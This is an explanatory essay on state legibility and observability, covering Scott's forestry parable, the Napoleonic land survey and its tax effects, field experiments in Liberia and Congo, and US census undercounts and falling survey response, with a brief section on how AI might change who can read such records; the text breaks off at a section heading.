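# State legibility: how governments make society observable enough to steer, and what AI changes

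## What legibility and observability mean

State legibility is the degree to which standard records describe a society in a form that an official with no local knowledge can read and act on. Governments increase it by surveying land, counting people, fixing surnames, standardizing weights and measures and compiling economic accounts. The term comes from *Seeing Like a State* (1998), in which the political scientist James C. Scott concluded that legibility was "a central problem in statecraft". Scott had set out to explain why states so often treat nomads, runaway slaves and other people who move around as a problem. He came to see efforts to settle them, like surnames, land registers and the metre, as ways of arranging a population so that officials could tax it, conscript it and prevent rebellion.

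Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, has a related idea called observability. A system is observable when engineers can work out its internal condition from its measured outputs over time. Governments face a similar problem because nobody can inspect a whole society. Officials instead infer its condition from tax receipts, census returns and other paper records.

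### Names and measures for strangers

Scott's 2010 Cato Unbound essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above*, describes a small road between Durham and Guilford in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it takes them to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Killingworth, Haddam, Madison and Meriden also have Durham Roads. These names work for residents, but if someone bleeding on "the Durham Road" calls an ambulance, the dispatcher can't tell which of at least five roads they mean. State maps therefore label the road between Durham and Guilford Route 77. That number identifies a single road in the whole state, but it no longer tells travellers where the road goes.

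Customary measures worked the same way. A Malaysian villager might give the distance to the next village as three rice-cookings, so a walker knows how long the trip will take. Irish tenants spoke of a farm of one cow or two cows, which was more useful than acreage for judging how well it could feed a family. But such measures were hard to compare or add up from far away. In the eighteenth century the *pinte* held 0.93 litres in Paris, 1.99 in Seine-en-Montagne and 3.33 in Précy-sous-Thil. A royal minister who wanted to compare prices or harvests across France had to learn each district's measures or rely on nobles and clergy who knew them. Scott calls such people "local trackers" and notes that they took full advantage of their position.

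Scott uses the term "state simplification" for an official description that deliberately keeps only what an administration needs. It leaves out much of what he calls *métis*, the practical know-how that people acquire by doing a thing and can rarely write down as rules. He gives the example of a work-to-rule strike, in which workers nearly halt production by following the written rules exactly.

### The counted forest

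Scott's main example is the scientific forestry that officials developed in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800. Wood was running short, and the older planning method gave poor forecasts. Foresters had divided each forest into equal plots, one for every year of the growth cycle, and assumed that each would yield the same amount of timber.

Johann Gottlieb Beckmann counted the trees of each size in a surveyed sample plot. His assistants walked abreast through the plot carrying nails in five colours, one for each size class, and tagged every tree with the matching nail. Each man started with a known number of nails, so subtracting the leftovers gave the number of trees in each class. Mathematicians then used the geometry of the cone to calculate the saleable wood in a standard tree (*Normalbaum*) of each class, and checked their figures against real trees. Scaling up from the sample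 gave the timber in the whole forest and, at assumed prices, the revenue. With tables of growth by size and age, a forester could plan the cutting from his office.

The tables omitted leaves that fed cattle, bark for tanning and medicine, fruit, resin, game, and the grazing and charcoal-burning on which villagers depended. Scott accepts these omissions, since any analysis has to leave things out. He is more interested in how the foresters then replanted the forest to suit the count. They cleared the underbrush, cut the number of species (often to Norway spruce alone) and planted trees of one age in straight rows. A crew with little training could now manage the forest by following a few written rules.

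For one generation of trees, roughly eighty years, this worked very well. The new forests reversed the decline in the wood supply and raised the return on the land, and foresters around the world copied them. The damage became obvious only after the second planting of conifers. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first spruces had apparently lived off soil built up by the old mixed forest. Without litter and dead wood, the new forests lost the insects, birds and fungi that renewed the soil, and their uniform stands were more vulnerable to storms and specialized pests. German foresters tried to repair the damage with nesting boxes and ant colonies that schoolchildren tended.

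Scott offers the story as a parable, and it should be read as one. He admits that the ecology was (and still is) only partly understood, and that villagers kept grazing livestock and poaching, so no real forest ever matched the plan. The political scientist David Laitin complained in a review of the book that an author who can draw on all of history will always find confirming cases. The story shows how a record can be accurate about what it covers, and profitable for decades, while something outside it deteriorates, but it does not show that simplification usually ends badly.

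### Observability, with an example

The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced observability around 1960 while working on systems that change over time by fixed linear rules. Such a system has an internal condition, a list of numbers that, together with any outside inputs, determines what happens next. Engineers call this list the system's "state", in a sense unrelated to governments. The system's output is whatever the instruments record. The system is observable if someone who knows the rules can work out its internal condition from a series of outputs. Otherwise, at least two different internal conditions produce the same outputs forever.

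Take a toy economy with two quantities. Formal income *f* passes through the books and informal income *i* does not. From one year to the next they follow

$$f_{\text{next}} = 0.8f + 0.3i, \qquad i_{\text{next}} = 0.9i$$

The tax office records formal income, *f*, but not informal income, *i*. The 0.3 might represent the share of informal income that is spent in registered shops and becomes formal income a year later. Suppose the office records 100 in the first year and 95 in the second. Formal income alone would have produced only 80 in the second year, so the other 15 must have come from informal income. The office can therefore calculate from two years of records that informal income in the first year was 15 divided by 0.3, or 50.

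If the 0.3 is instead zero, informal earnings do not affect formal income. Formal income then runs 100, 80, 64 whatever *i* is, so another century of tax records would not help determine *i*.

| Recorded formal income | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link of 0.3, informal income starts at 50 | 100 | 95 | 89.5 |
| Link of 0.3, informal income starts at 200 | 100 | 140 | 166 |
| No link, informal income starts at 50 | 100 | 80 | 64 |
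| No link, informal income starts at 200 | 100 | 80 | 64 |

The general test writes each year's output as a row of weights on the starting values of *f* and *i*. In the first year the office sees *f* alone, so the row is (1, 0). In the second it sees 0.8*f* + 0.3*i*, so the row is (0.8, 0.3). The determinant of these two rows is 0.3. Because this is not zero, the two equations have exactly one solution. Without the link, the determinant is zero and the second year's output adds no information.

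For a real government, a system can pass the test and still be hopeless to observe in practice, because the figures contain errors. If each year's figure for *f* may be off by 1, the estimate of *i* may be off by as much as 6. With a link of 0.03 instead of 0.3, it may be off by 60, which is more than the 50 that the office was trying to find. The office also has to know the rules. If the true link were 0.2 and the office believed it was 0.3, it would record 90 in the second year and infer an informal income of about 33 instead of 50. So besides the data, the office needs a model, meaning an internal stand-in for the economy from which it can infer what it does not see.

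Early modern tax officials in parts of Denmark and Norway could estimate a village's arable land and guess at its harvest, but these estimates missed much of the villagers' living, which came from fishing, hunting, resin and charcoal on common land. Scott judges that income almost impossible to monitor. By contrast, timber yield in the German forest did depend on the soil, so the yield figures carried information about it, but about a century late. Foresters had made the forest highly legible, yet the condition of the soil, which mattered most for the forest's future, remained hidden.

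### Where the analogy is weak

An engineer can usually assume that a system's rules stay the same while she measures it, but a government can't. Scott acknowledges that his forest comparison breaks down here, because taxpayers, unlike trees, are political actors who flee, evade and revolt. He writes of a "fiscal Heisenberg principle", borrowing from physics the idea that observing a thing can change it.

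Scott's example is the French tax on doors and windows, introduced in November 1798 by the Directory, which then governed France. Collectors counted a house's openings from outside, without entering or measuring it, on the assumption that larger houses have more of them. In March 1799 the legislature doubled the tax to cover the year's spending, but spared homes with one door and one window from the increase (*Loi qui ordonne la perception, pour l'an VII, d'un supplément*, Bulletin des Lois). Owners blocked up openings, and peasants built and renovated houses with as few as possible. The treasury could recover the lost revenue by raising the rate per opening, but that gave owners more reason to brick up windows. Scott holds that the tax harmed rural health for more than a century. He dates its abolition to 1917, though some French accounts say 1926.

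He gives no measurements for the harm to health, so that part of the story is plausible but unproven. There is better evidence of avoidance in England, which taxed windows from 1696 to 1851. In *The Window Tax*, Schwab and Oates (2014) used local tax records on individual houses and found compelling evidence that people had boarded up windows, or built houses with very few, to lower their bills. In terms of the toy economy, the tax changed the coefficients, because the number of openings had been a fair guide to a house's size only until people were taxed on it.

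The other weakness is that governments remake what they observe. Scott compares state simplifications to abridged maps that can change the territory when backed by law. A land survey that assigns every parcel to one taxable owner helps create that kind of ownership. Surnames spread in a similar way. When Florence tried to register its inhabitants in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. Scott interprets these differences as a sign of how far the city's administration reached. The remaking is never complete. During the land reforms in Russia before the First World War, some peasants registered consolidated farms but went on ploughing their scattered strips.

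A government can make a society more observable by measuring more of it or by simplifying it so there is less to measure, as the foresters did when they planted a single species. Simplifying lowers what cyberneticians call variety, the number of distinguishable conditions a system can be in.

### Who gains when officials cannot see

Legibility alone is an ordinary tool of government. Scott counts public health and relief for the poor among its uses, and he does not oppose legibility itself. He argues that the great disasters of planning needed four things together: a legible society, an ideology with boundless confidence in rational design, an authoritarian state willing to impose the design, and a civil society too weak to resist.

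Scott suggests that local knowledge and arrangements protect people from a blundering state. In *Perhaps. And Sometimes*, a reply to Scott's essay in Cato Unbound, the economist J. Bradford DeLong answers "perhaps" and "sometimes", and argues that a state that cannot see its society cannot restrain bandits or local strongmen either. In 542 the emperor Justinian complained that great landlords were hiring away his soldiers and using them on their own estates. One such landlord was Flavius Apion. His tenant Anoup, whose cattle had died and who had borrowed 15 gold coins, wrote to him to beg for mercy. Anoup was legally free, yet he called himself a slave and Apion his lord. The emperor could not see what went on in that countryside, and DeLong doubts that Anoup found this liberating.

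One petition is weak evidence of how tenants lived, especially since its language may well have been conventional. But Scott's own material supports DeLong. French lords lent grain in small baskets and demanded repayment in large ones, and one historian estimates that the bushel they used to collect the main feudal rent grew by a third between 1674 and 1716. Peasants who asked for one king, one law and one measure were asking for more legibility. Legibility could have done only so much for Anoup, though, because in DeLong's story Apion had himself headed Justinian's administration in the East, so better records of his estates would have gone through him.

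### The question AI raises

That makes it important who holds the records and who can read them, and AI raises this concern in a new form. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden AI takeover. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems have always needed human labour and thought to run. As AI replaces that participation, both kinds of influence would weaken, and losses in one system would make losses in the others more likely. These mechanisms are a forecast, and people dispute them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share.

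States now rely on people to observe society for them. A forester could read his own tables, and a tax inspector who inferred an informal income of 50 could show a colleague the calculation. If an AI system makes the inferences, it may estimate far more about a society than any ministry could before. Its estimates may reach officials and citizens in a form they can follow, or may stay inside a system that neither can read. A private firm may own that system, and Scott thought that large firms simplify at least as drastically as states, except that a firm's simplifications must be profitable.

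Five questions can be used to compare cases as different as Napoleon's land survey and software that screens Medicare claims. What do officials measure? What do they discard? Who holds the resulting model? How do the people measured respond? Who can read the result and contest it? Under the French tax, collectors counted doors and windows and ignored everything else about the house. The tax administration held the rolls, and owners bricked up their windows in response. A householder who doubted the count could walk outside and check it.

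## The Napoleonic land survey of France

A cadastre is a land register and map that records each parcel, its owner and its value. The French Ministère des Finances' 1811 manual, *Recueil méthodique des lois, décrets, réglemens, instructions et décisions sur le cadastre*, reduces the work to two operations: measuring the territory and estimating the income it yields. Scott called the cadastral map the "crowning artefact" of the simplification behind modern states. The French survey covered more than 100 million parcels, making it a good case for asking how much power such a record gives a government.

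### A tax on an unknown income

In 1791 the revolutionary assembly created a tax on income from land, the *contribution foncière*. It promised the treasury a fixed 240 million livres and promised owners that none would pay more than a fifth of that income. Both promises could hold only if French land yielded at least 1,200 million a year, and nobody knew whether it did. If it yielded 1,100 million, a tax of one fifth would raise only 220 million, and the assembly would have to give up 20 million or let the average rate rise to nearly 22 percent.

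In practice the law started from a fixed sum, which it divided each year among the departments, the main administrative districts. Each department's council divided its share among smaller districts, whose councils divided theirs among the communes (villages and towns). Local assessors then split the commune's share among its landowners. If an owner won a reduction, his commune had to make up the money the following year. The Ministère des Finances conceded that legislators could not know how rich each department was. The councils below them had the same problem, and everyone along the chain had a reason to understate their wealth.

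A tax of this kind also provides very little information about its base. Paris demanded the same total whether the land yielded 1,100 million or 1,800 million, so receipts were about as useful for estimating landed income as the tax records in the toy economy without a link. Arrears gave only a vague hint, because they could reflect an excessive quota, a bad harvest or a weak collector. In September 1797 every department was at least 10 percent behind, and some were almost 60 percent behind.

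*The Limits of Informational Capacity* (Anne Degrave, 2024) gives figures from an 1817 progress report by the survey's commissioner. Landowners in Cantal paid an average of 16.6 percent of their income in tax, while those in neighbouring Haute-Loire paid 10 percent. Individual rates ranged from 2.4 to 50 percent within a department, and from 0.2 to 91 percent nationally. For individuals, the report lists only the highest and lowest rates, so it doesn't show how many people paid them. The accuracy of all these rates also depends on whether the surveyors had valued the land correctly.

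### Trying to avoid the full survey

Surveying every parcel was expensive, so the government first tried several cheaper methods. In 1801 it ordered new tax rolls based on owners' declarations of their incomes, but the owners did not report honestly. In 1802 it turned to a sample of 1,800 communes, drawn by lot, according to Archives de Touraine's *L'établissement du cadastre napoléonien*. Surveyors would map and value these communes, and each prefect (the government's representative in a department) would estimate the rest by comparison. The prefects did the work, but all of them warned that using the results would worsen the inequalities.

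The sample maps also grouped land by crop rather than by owner, so a ploughed field of thirty *arpents* with ten owners appeared as a single shape. To divide these blocks among their owners, the ministry asked owners to declare only the area of their land, which seemed easier to obtain than their income. Few replied. The declared areas added up to far less than the area on the map, so officials could prove that a commune's owners were collectively understating their land, but they couldn't tell which ones.

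Tax officials then went from house to house collecting declarations, and eventually produced usable registers for several communes in each department. The ministry asked for the ten largest increases and the ten largest decreases in each of these communes. Some owners had been paying half of their income in tax, while some of their neighbours paid a hundredth. The ministry reported that everyone in a commune paid the same rate under the new rolls, between an eighth and a tenth. These figures come from the ministry's own manual defending its survey, but mayors had checked and signed the lists.

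In July 1807 Napoleon complained, in a passage that Le Monde quotes, that half-measures always waste time and money. He demanded a survey and valuation of every parcel of land in the Empire. The finance law of 15 September 1807 launched this survey, the parcel cadastre, which the government hoped to finish in eight years.

### What the surveyors recorded

Every year the prefect chose one or two cantons, groups of about fourteen communes, to survey. Surveyors first fixed the boundaries of the communes and settled any disputes over them. They then mapped the parcels, each a piece of land with one owner and one use, so a farmer's meadow and his adjoining vineyard counted separately. Finally, an expert valued the land by placing each parcel in one of up to five quality classes for its type of crop and setting a value for each class based on local rents and food prices.

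The taxable figure was net income. *Principes des évaluations*, the part of the manual on valuation, defines this as what remains after the costs of cultivation, seed, harvesting, upkeep and transport to market. The expert averaged it over a set number of years. Clerks then added up the figures for each owner's scattered parcels to get his total income from land.

This calculation deliberately ignored good and bad years and the owner's debts and other earnings. It also left most of the value of buildings out of the permanent assessment, because houses can burn down or be built between surveys. The cadastre counted only the ground under a house, valued as first-class ploughland, and assessors taxed the rest separately. The map did not settle who owned the land. Revolutionary governments had confiscated and sold estates from the Church and the nobility, and ruling on those titles would have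 reopened the dispute over them. Surveyors also did not plan to redraw the map as the land changed. When a parcel changed hands, clerks recorded it only in the registers, as the Archives d'Orléans Métropole explain.

The ministry wanted the assessed incomes to stay fixed until a general revision, arguing reasonably that this would protect the taxpayer. If the assessed income of the whole Empire came to 1,800 million and the law set the tax at 200 million, everybody would pay one ninth of his assessed income. An owner could look up his assessed income and divide it by nine to work out his bill, and a jealous neighbour among the assessors could no longer raise it.

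The valuation was harder to check. Experts had to work from rents and prices that nobody collected systematically, and under the manual they had to approximate when the evidence conflicted. The manual has more than a hundred pages on valuation and covers over thirty special cases. Vineyards were especially hard to value because they required a large initial investment. An official in the department capital then adjusted the values so that communes in the same canton bore equal burdens, though Degrave doubts that the official could do this objectively without local knowledge. The central state controlled the process throughout. The prefect appointed the experts, who could not own property in the canton they valued, and mayors could only advise.

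### Landowners take over the valuation

Surveyors had covered about a third of France when Napoleon fell in 1814. Under the restored monarchy, communes whose taxes had risen because of the survey complained and got the increases cancelled. The new royalist majority disliked the project, partly because they considered it excessive centralization and partly because it seemed to legitimize the confiscations made during the Revolution. They cut the funding, and work slowed sharply.

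A law of 31 July 1821 made the survey optional and left the departments to pay for it. Local landowners, rather than an outside expert, would value the land. The law also confined the cadastre to equalizing taxes within each commune, so France gave up on correcting tax differences between departments, like the one between Cantal and Haute-Loire. One critic in parliament complained of local experts who were "more often ignorant than skilled". Surveying continued on these terms, and by 1846 every commune had its cadastre.

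Meanwhile the state relied less and less on the land tax. Indirect taxes, such as those on goods, grew from 20 percent of ordinary revenue at the start of the century to around 60 percent from the 1820s on. Direct taxes, including the land tax, fell from 40 percent before 1820 to under 30 percent in the 1850s. Politicians defended a fixed land tax as protection for rural producers.

### Did the survey raise more tax?

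Degrave set out to test whether the cadastre strengthened the state as Scott's account would suggest. French departmental archives have digitized nearly all the maps, so she could work out when surveyors reached each of 2,697 cantons, or 93 percent of those that existed in 1807. For tax revenue, where her data covered whole departments, she estimated

$$Y_{d,t} = \beta S_{d,t} + \gamma X_{d,t} + \alpha_d + \lambda_t + \varepsilon_{d,t}$$

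Here *Y* is the land tax from department *d* in year *t*, and *S* is the share of its area with a cadastre. α accounts for lasting differences between departments, such as soil, and λ for events that affected the whole country in a given year. *X* holds other controls, including population, and ε is the error. The coefficient β shows whether revenue grew more in departments where the survey advanced faster. This difference-in-differences design assumes that land tax revenue would have followed parallel trends across departments if the survey had advanced at the same speed everywhere. Degrave could not test this assumption formally, but departments where the survey advanced quickly and those where it advanced slowly had similar trends beforehand.

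Degrave found no gain in revenue during the roll-out. If anything, the land tax fell as the survey progressed. She also looked at tax collectors' careers, because a state with good records should rely less on local men, and at spending on the soldiers whom the treasury lodged with late payers. Neither changed as one would expect if tax administration had become stronger. Her political explanation is that landowners tolerated the survey on the understanding that the tax would stay low and fixed, and that after 1821 they helped value their own land.

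The treasury had long set the total tax before dividing it up, so the result is less surprising than it looks. A better map could make the division fairer without raising more revenue, and officials said the survey was meant to make taxation fairer. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that legibility by itself raises revenue, but not against the survey as a remedy for unequal taxation. Early evidence on fairness within communes is encouraging, but it comes from an interested party, and a later law dropped the comparison between communes altogether.

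To measure long-run effects, Degrave compared neighbouring communes across canton borders where one canton was surveyed centrally before 1821 and the other locally afterwards. In 1881, the earliest year with figures for each commune, the centrally surveyed communes paid about 3.5 percent more direct tax per person. She suggests that people may have considered an outsider's valuation fairer and become more willing to pay.

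That mechanism is a guess. The communes with the central survey were also closer to administrative capitals at the outset, and had more people and less rugged land than the others. Degrave adjusted for these differences but could not rule out others. The central surveys were also done earlier, so some of the 3.5 percent could come from having had a cadastre for longer.

The map had other uses. Five years after a centralized survey, cantons were 3.6 percent more likely to have an approved public works project. Communes also became more likely to rent out or sell their common land, though the evidence for this is rough and covers only 28 departments. An official map made boundaries clearer, and a commune could use the valuation to see what it could earn by leasing its pasture. This remaking of the land, which Scott described, went ahead even though the fiscal reform had stalled. In the abstract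 of the published version of the study, *The Limits of Information Capacity* (Comparative Political Studies, 2026), Degrave puts more weight on unstable politics and concludes that the cadastre failed as broad fiscal reform but arguably extended the state's reach locally.

### Evidence from other countries

Comparisons between countries show more favourable results, but they mostly measure something else. *Land Property Rights, Cadasters and Economic Growth* (D'Arcy, Nistotskaya and Olsson, 2021) traces state cadastres in 159 countries from the year 1000 to 2015. In its preferred estimate, for 1950 to 2015, moving from no cadastre to a full mapped one was associated with an immediate rise of about 2 percent in income per person. A more typical partial reform was associated with a rise of 0.65 percent. In a second dataset, covering 1960 to 2010, a full reform was associated with a long-run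 rise of 53 percent, compared with 21 percent for a transition to democracy.

It is hard to believe that land records alone caused a gain of 53 percent, and the three researchers do not claim that they did. They point out that governments often introduce cadastres alongside other reforms, citing France in 1807 as an example. Napoleon's government also produced a civil code and regular censuses in the same decade.

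Their main explanation is secure property. A farmer with a recorded title can borrow against his land, sell it more easily and invest without fear of losing it. In Taiwan, where the Japanese colonial government introduced land registration in 1905, recorded sales rose from 4,499 parcels that year to 51,137 the next, though some of these may be sales that would previously have gone unrecorded. Napoleon's map was not legal proof of ownership, so this mechanism should have been much weaker in France. That would fit with Degrave finding no clear effect on banks, urban growth or farming.

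Degrave cites the same cross-country work as finding no link between cadastres and better collection of direct taxes. Vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer (2023), however, conclude in *No taxation without informational foundation* that information capacity, a state's ability to collect and process information about its people and territory, helps it to tax. Their evidence is cross-national statistics and histories of Argentina and Chile. Degrave reads these histories as also showing that building a cadastre in those countries depended heavily on the cooperation of elites. The two findings could both be right if a tax system needs information but doesn't always use what it has. Sweden, for example, began a cadastre in 1628 for tax purposes but never used it directly to revise the tax.

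Elites who can't stop a cadastre can still influence it to keep their taxes low and support their claims to land. Mariano Sánchez-Talanquer's *One-Eyed State* (2020), as Degrave summarizes it, distinguishes Colombia's cadastres before 1935, which local elites influenced, from the centralized one that followed, and counts only the centralized one as real legibility. Undervaluation is a natural way to keep taxes low, because the register can show an estate's owner and boundaries correctly while the owner still pays very little. A count of countries with cadastres would treat such a register as a success.

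The French state in the nineteenth century also monitored property closely while taxing it lightly. According to *Inherited Wealth and State Curiosity in Nineteenth-Century France*, officials used the inheritance tax mainly to register and track property as it passed between generations, and its rates stayed the same for the whole century.

### Tax notices in Liberia and city chiefs in Congo

In historical cases, it is hard to separate the effect of better records from everything else that affects whether people pay tax. Two field experiments come closer. *Becoming Legible to the State* (2021), by the economist Oyebola Okunogbe, reports one in Liberia that randomly varied the tax notices sent to property owners. Some notices named the owner and included a photograph of the property, which showed that the government knew who owed the tax. These details raised payment only when the notice also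 spelled out the penalties for not paying. Notices with both roughly quadrupled the payment rate, but most owners still did not pay.

In *Local Elites as State Capacity* (2022), Balán, Bergeron and colleagues studied a property tax campaign in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The provincial government randomly assigned some neighbourhoods to state tax collectors and others to city chiefs, local leaders who know the residents. Compared with state collectors, chiefs raised the share of owners who paid by 3.2 percentage points and brought in 44 percent more revenue. Chiefs also took more bribes, but the researchers found no damage to trust in the government.

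In a third group of neighbourhoods, state collectors consulted the chief before setting out. The results from this group suggest that chiefs did better because they knew which households were likely to pay and visited those, rather than because they were better at persuading people to pay. This knowledge, which a list of properties and sums due did not contain, is a modest example of Scott's *métis*, and here it helped the treasury.

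Local people improved tax collection in Kananga but apparently weakened it in France. The chiefs in Kananga were collecting from other people, whereas French landowners after 1821 were valuing land on which they themselves paid tax. Local knowledge seems to help a government when the person who has it does not gain by hiding it. Bribery shows that the chiefs' interests did not fully match the treasury's either.

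With a cadastre, an official can tell who owns land in a village he has never visited and how much tax each owner owes. It also gives owners a figure to dispute, and it can expose a neighbour who pays only a hundredth of his income. To tax land effectively, a state also needs a credible penalty, as in Liberia, a valuer whose own tax bill is not at stake, and politicians willing to use the figures. France had mapped every commune by 1846, but by then its legislators had decided to keep the land tax low.

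## The census and official surveys in the United States

The United States government has less choice about using its census than French legislators had about using their land survey. The Constitution requires a count of the population every ten years and divides seats in the House of Representatives among the states based on that count. Originally it divided direct taxes the same way. James Madison argued in *Federalist* No. 54 that this would discourage states from exaggerating their populations to win seats, because a higher count would also raise their taxes. Congress rarely levied such taxes, so the states had far more to gain than to lose from a high count.

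### From marshals to a monthly sample

In 1790 federal marshals and their assistants went from house to house, recording the name of each head of household and the number of free white males aged 16 and over, younger free white males, free white females, other free people and slaves. (The Constitution counted a slave as three-fifths of a person when dividing House seats among the states.) Each assistant had to post copies of his returns in two public places, where neighbours could look for mistakes. The marshals and assistants counted about 3.9 million people.

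Clerks tallying by hand took most of a decade to finish the 1880 census. For the 1890 census, the government used electric machines designed by the engineer Herman Hollerith. Clerks punched holes in a card to record each person's details, and a press pushed pins against the card. Wherever a pin passed through a hole, it dipped into mercury and closed a circuit, which advanced a counter by one. The census office had a national total within months.

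A census every ten years was little help in the Depression, when the government did not know how many people were out of work. Statisticians turned to random samples. In the 1940 census they asked extra questions of about one person in twenty, and that year a New Deal agency began a monthly survey of unemployment. The Census Bureau took over the survey in 1942, and the survey's successor, the Current Population Survey, has supplied the official unemployment figures ever since, according to a notice in The Census Project's *FRN for the Current Population Survey 2026 Field Test* (2026).

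Interviewers now try to reach about 60,000 households a month, according to *CPS Response Rates* from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the survey's results. They contact each household eight times over 16 months and ask what its members did during one particular week. BLS classifies each adult as employed, unemployed or outside the labour force. People without a job who have given up looking count as outside the labour force, so the headline unemployment rate excludes them.

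### How a sample stands for a nation

A net change of fewer than 50 answers can move the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point, according to BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026). That implies a sample of just under 50,000 people in the labour force, standing for roughly 170 million. If the Bureau drew 50,000 people independently and at random, and 4.3 percent were unemployed, the margin of error at 90 percent confidence would be

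$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.043 \times 0.957}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.0015$$

or 0.15 percentage points. Nine samples in ten would land that close to the true rate. The size of the country does not appear in the formula, because each draw has a 4.3 percent chance of finding an unemployed person whether the labour force is 17 million or 170 million. BLS complains that one respondent now stands for about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago. For the national rate, population growth does no harm in itself. The damage comes from having fewer answers.

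The real survey is less precise than this calculation suggests. Interviewers ask about everybody in a household, and the Bureau picks households in selected areas to reduce travel. People who live together or near each other are often in similar circumstances, so each extra answer adds less information. *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?*, a commentary from the Brookings think tank, puts the range around a rate of 4.3 percent at 4.0 to 4.6.

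All of this assumes that the people in the sample answer. If some refuse, the survey's error from non-response is

$$(1-r)(u_R - u_N)$$

where *r* is the response rate, *u*<sub>R</sub> is unemployment among those who answer and *u*<sub>N</sub> is unemployment among those who don't. Suppose 68 percent respond, with unemployment of 4.3 percent, and the rate among the rest is 6 percent. The survey is then too low by 0.32 × 1.7, or about 0.54 points, and the true rate is 4.8 percent. Interviewing ten times as many people would shrink the margin of error and leave this mistake as large as before.

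Statisticians can't detect the problem from the answers, which would look the same if the rate among refusers were 4.3 percent. This is the same problem as in the toy economy without a link. Statisticians partly correct for it by giving more weight to groups that answer less often, such as young people, whose numbers they know from other sources. The correction works only to the extent that the young people who answer resemble those who don't.

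### Who the census misses

The census tries to reach everybody, but some people don't respond to it either. To estimate how many people it missed, the Bureau runs a separate survey and matches the two lists. Suppose the census recorded 900 people in a district, and the later survey found 500, of whom 450 were also in the census. The census apparently caught 90 percent of residents, so the district has about 1,000. People who avoid both lists make the real gap larger than the estimate.

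For 2020 the Bureau's estimates were as follows.

| Group | Net error in the 2020 count |
|---|---|
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | 5.6% too low |
| Hispanic people | 5.0% too low |
| Black people | 3.3% too low |
| Children under five | 2.8% too low |
| Non-Hispanic white people | 1.6% too high |
| Asian people | 2.6% too high |
| Whole population | 0.2% too low |

The census's net undercount for the whole population was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but only because duplicates and records filled in by statistical estimation nearly offset the roughly 18.8 million people it omitted. Birth records suggest that the net undercount of young children was about 5 percent.

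Small errors in the census can change how many House seats a state gets. New York would have kept the seat it lost after 2020 if the census had counted 89 more residents. *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American Statistical Association, notes that federal statistics also help determine where hundreds of billions of dollars go each year. Yet the Census Bureau can't use its published estimates of census errors to correct the allocation of seats, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that federal law forbids sampling for that purpose.

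The Census Bureau has cut its 2026 field test for the 2030 census from five sites to two. Pierson and colleagues cite news reports that the test's questionnaire includes a citizenship question, which could discourage immigrant households from responding. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, concluded that the test won't show whether some of the planned methods work, according to The Census Project's *June 2026 Census Project Update* (2026).

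### The 1940 census and internment

Some people have good reason to stay out of the census. In February 1942 President Roosevelt authorized the army to remove people from military areas, and the government then interned around 120,000 Japanese Americans, most of them citizens. The Census Bureau helped by using the 1940 returns to tabulate how many people of Japanese ancestry lived in small areas, down to the block in some cities. These tables contained no names, so they did not breach the confidentiality of any individual return, but the army could still use them to see where to go and how many people to expect.

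In March 1942 Congress allowed the Census Bureau to give individual records to other agencies for use in the war. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson later found that in 1943 the Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area.

Current law forbids the Census Bureau to release anyone's answers to other agencies, including the police and immigration authorities. Staff swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality and can go to prison for up to five years if they break it. Individual census records stay closed for 72 years. These rules protect strongly against curious officials and leaks, but less against a government that wants to locate a group, because published tables may be enough for that and Congress could suspend the rules again.

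Detailed tables can expose individuals too. If a block has one Korean family, a table of that block by ethnicity describes the family. In 2020 the Census Bureau added small random errors to local counts to prevent this, which annoyed many data users. Pierson and colleagues report that the Department of Commerce banned such techniques in June 2026 but left the Bureau free to merge categories or withhold figures. The Bureau will probably have to publish less about small places or accept a greater risk of exposing the people who live there.

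### Falling response

Responding to the household survey is voluntary and takes about ten minutes, according to BLS. GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026) reports that the survey's response rate fell from 87 percent in 2015 to 69 percent in 2025. The response rate for the survey of employers, which measures the number of jobs, fell from 62 to 42 percent. In April 2025 BLS relaxed the household survey's precision standard, raising the smallest monthly change in the unemployment rate it must be able to detect from 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

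The government shutdown that autumn reduced response further. Interviewers skipped October. The Bureau sent no advance letters for November, and the response rate that month hit a record low of 64 percent. By February 2026 the rate had returned to its previous downward trend. However, *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026), an analysis for the Atlanta Fed, found that households recruited before the shutdown were holding up the average. Among households recruited afterwards, 12 of 13 response rates were below trend. The households recruited earlier will have left the sample by January 2027.

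The Brookings commentary concludes that falling response rates have "probably not" biased the best-known economic statistics. Several official studies of non-response found little bias, and one estimate suggests that bias may not become a problem until response rates drop below 30 percent. GAO's review of the research broadly agrees about unemployment, but it found no studies covering the years after 2021. Miller and Pitts cite evidence that people who are out of work are more likely to be missing from later interviews, which would make the published unemployment rate too low. The Brookings conclusion seems a fair best guess, but it relies on evidence from when more people responded.

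The Census Bureau can measure and correct non-response bias in its survey's income estimates because tax records exist whether or not a household answers. *Threats to Headline Economic Statistics* (Johnson 2026), a paper for Brookings, reports that Census researchers linked survey households to their tax records and found no bias before the pandemic, but that since 2020 non-response has pushed the income estimates too high. The Bureau published adjusted weights to correct this. No tax return shows whether somebody looked for work last month, so a similar bias in unemployment would be harder to catch.

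### A dismissal over revised figures

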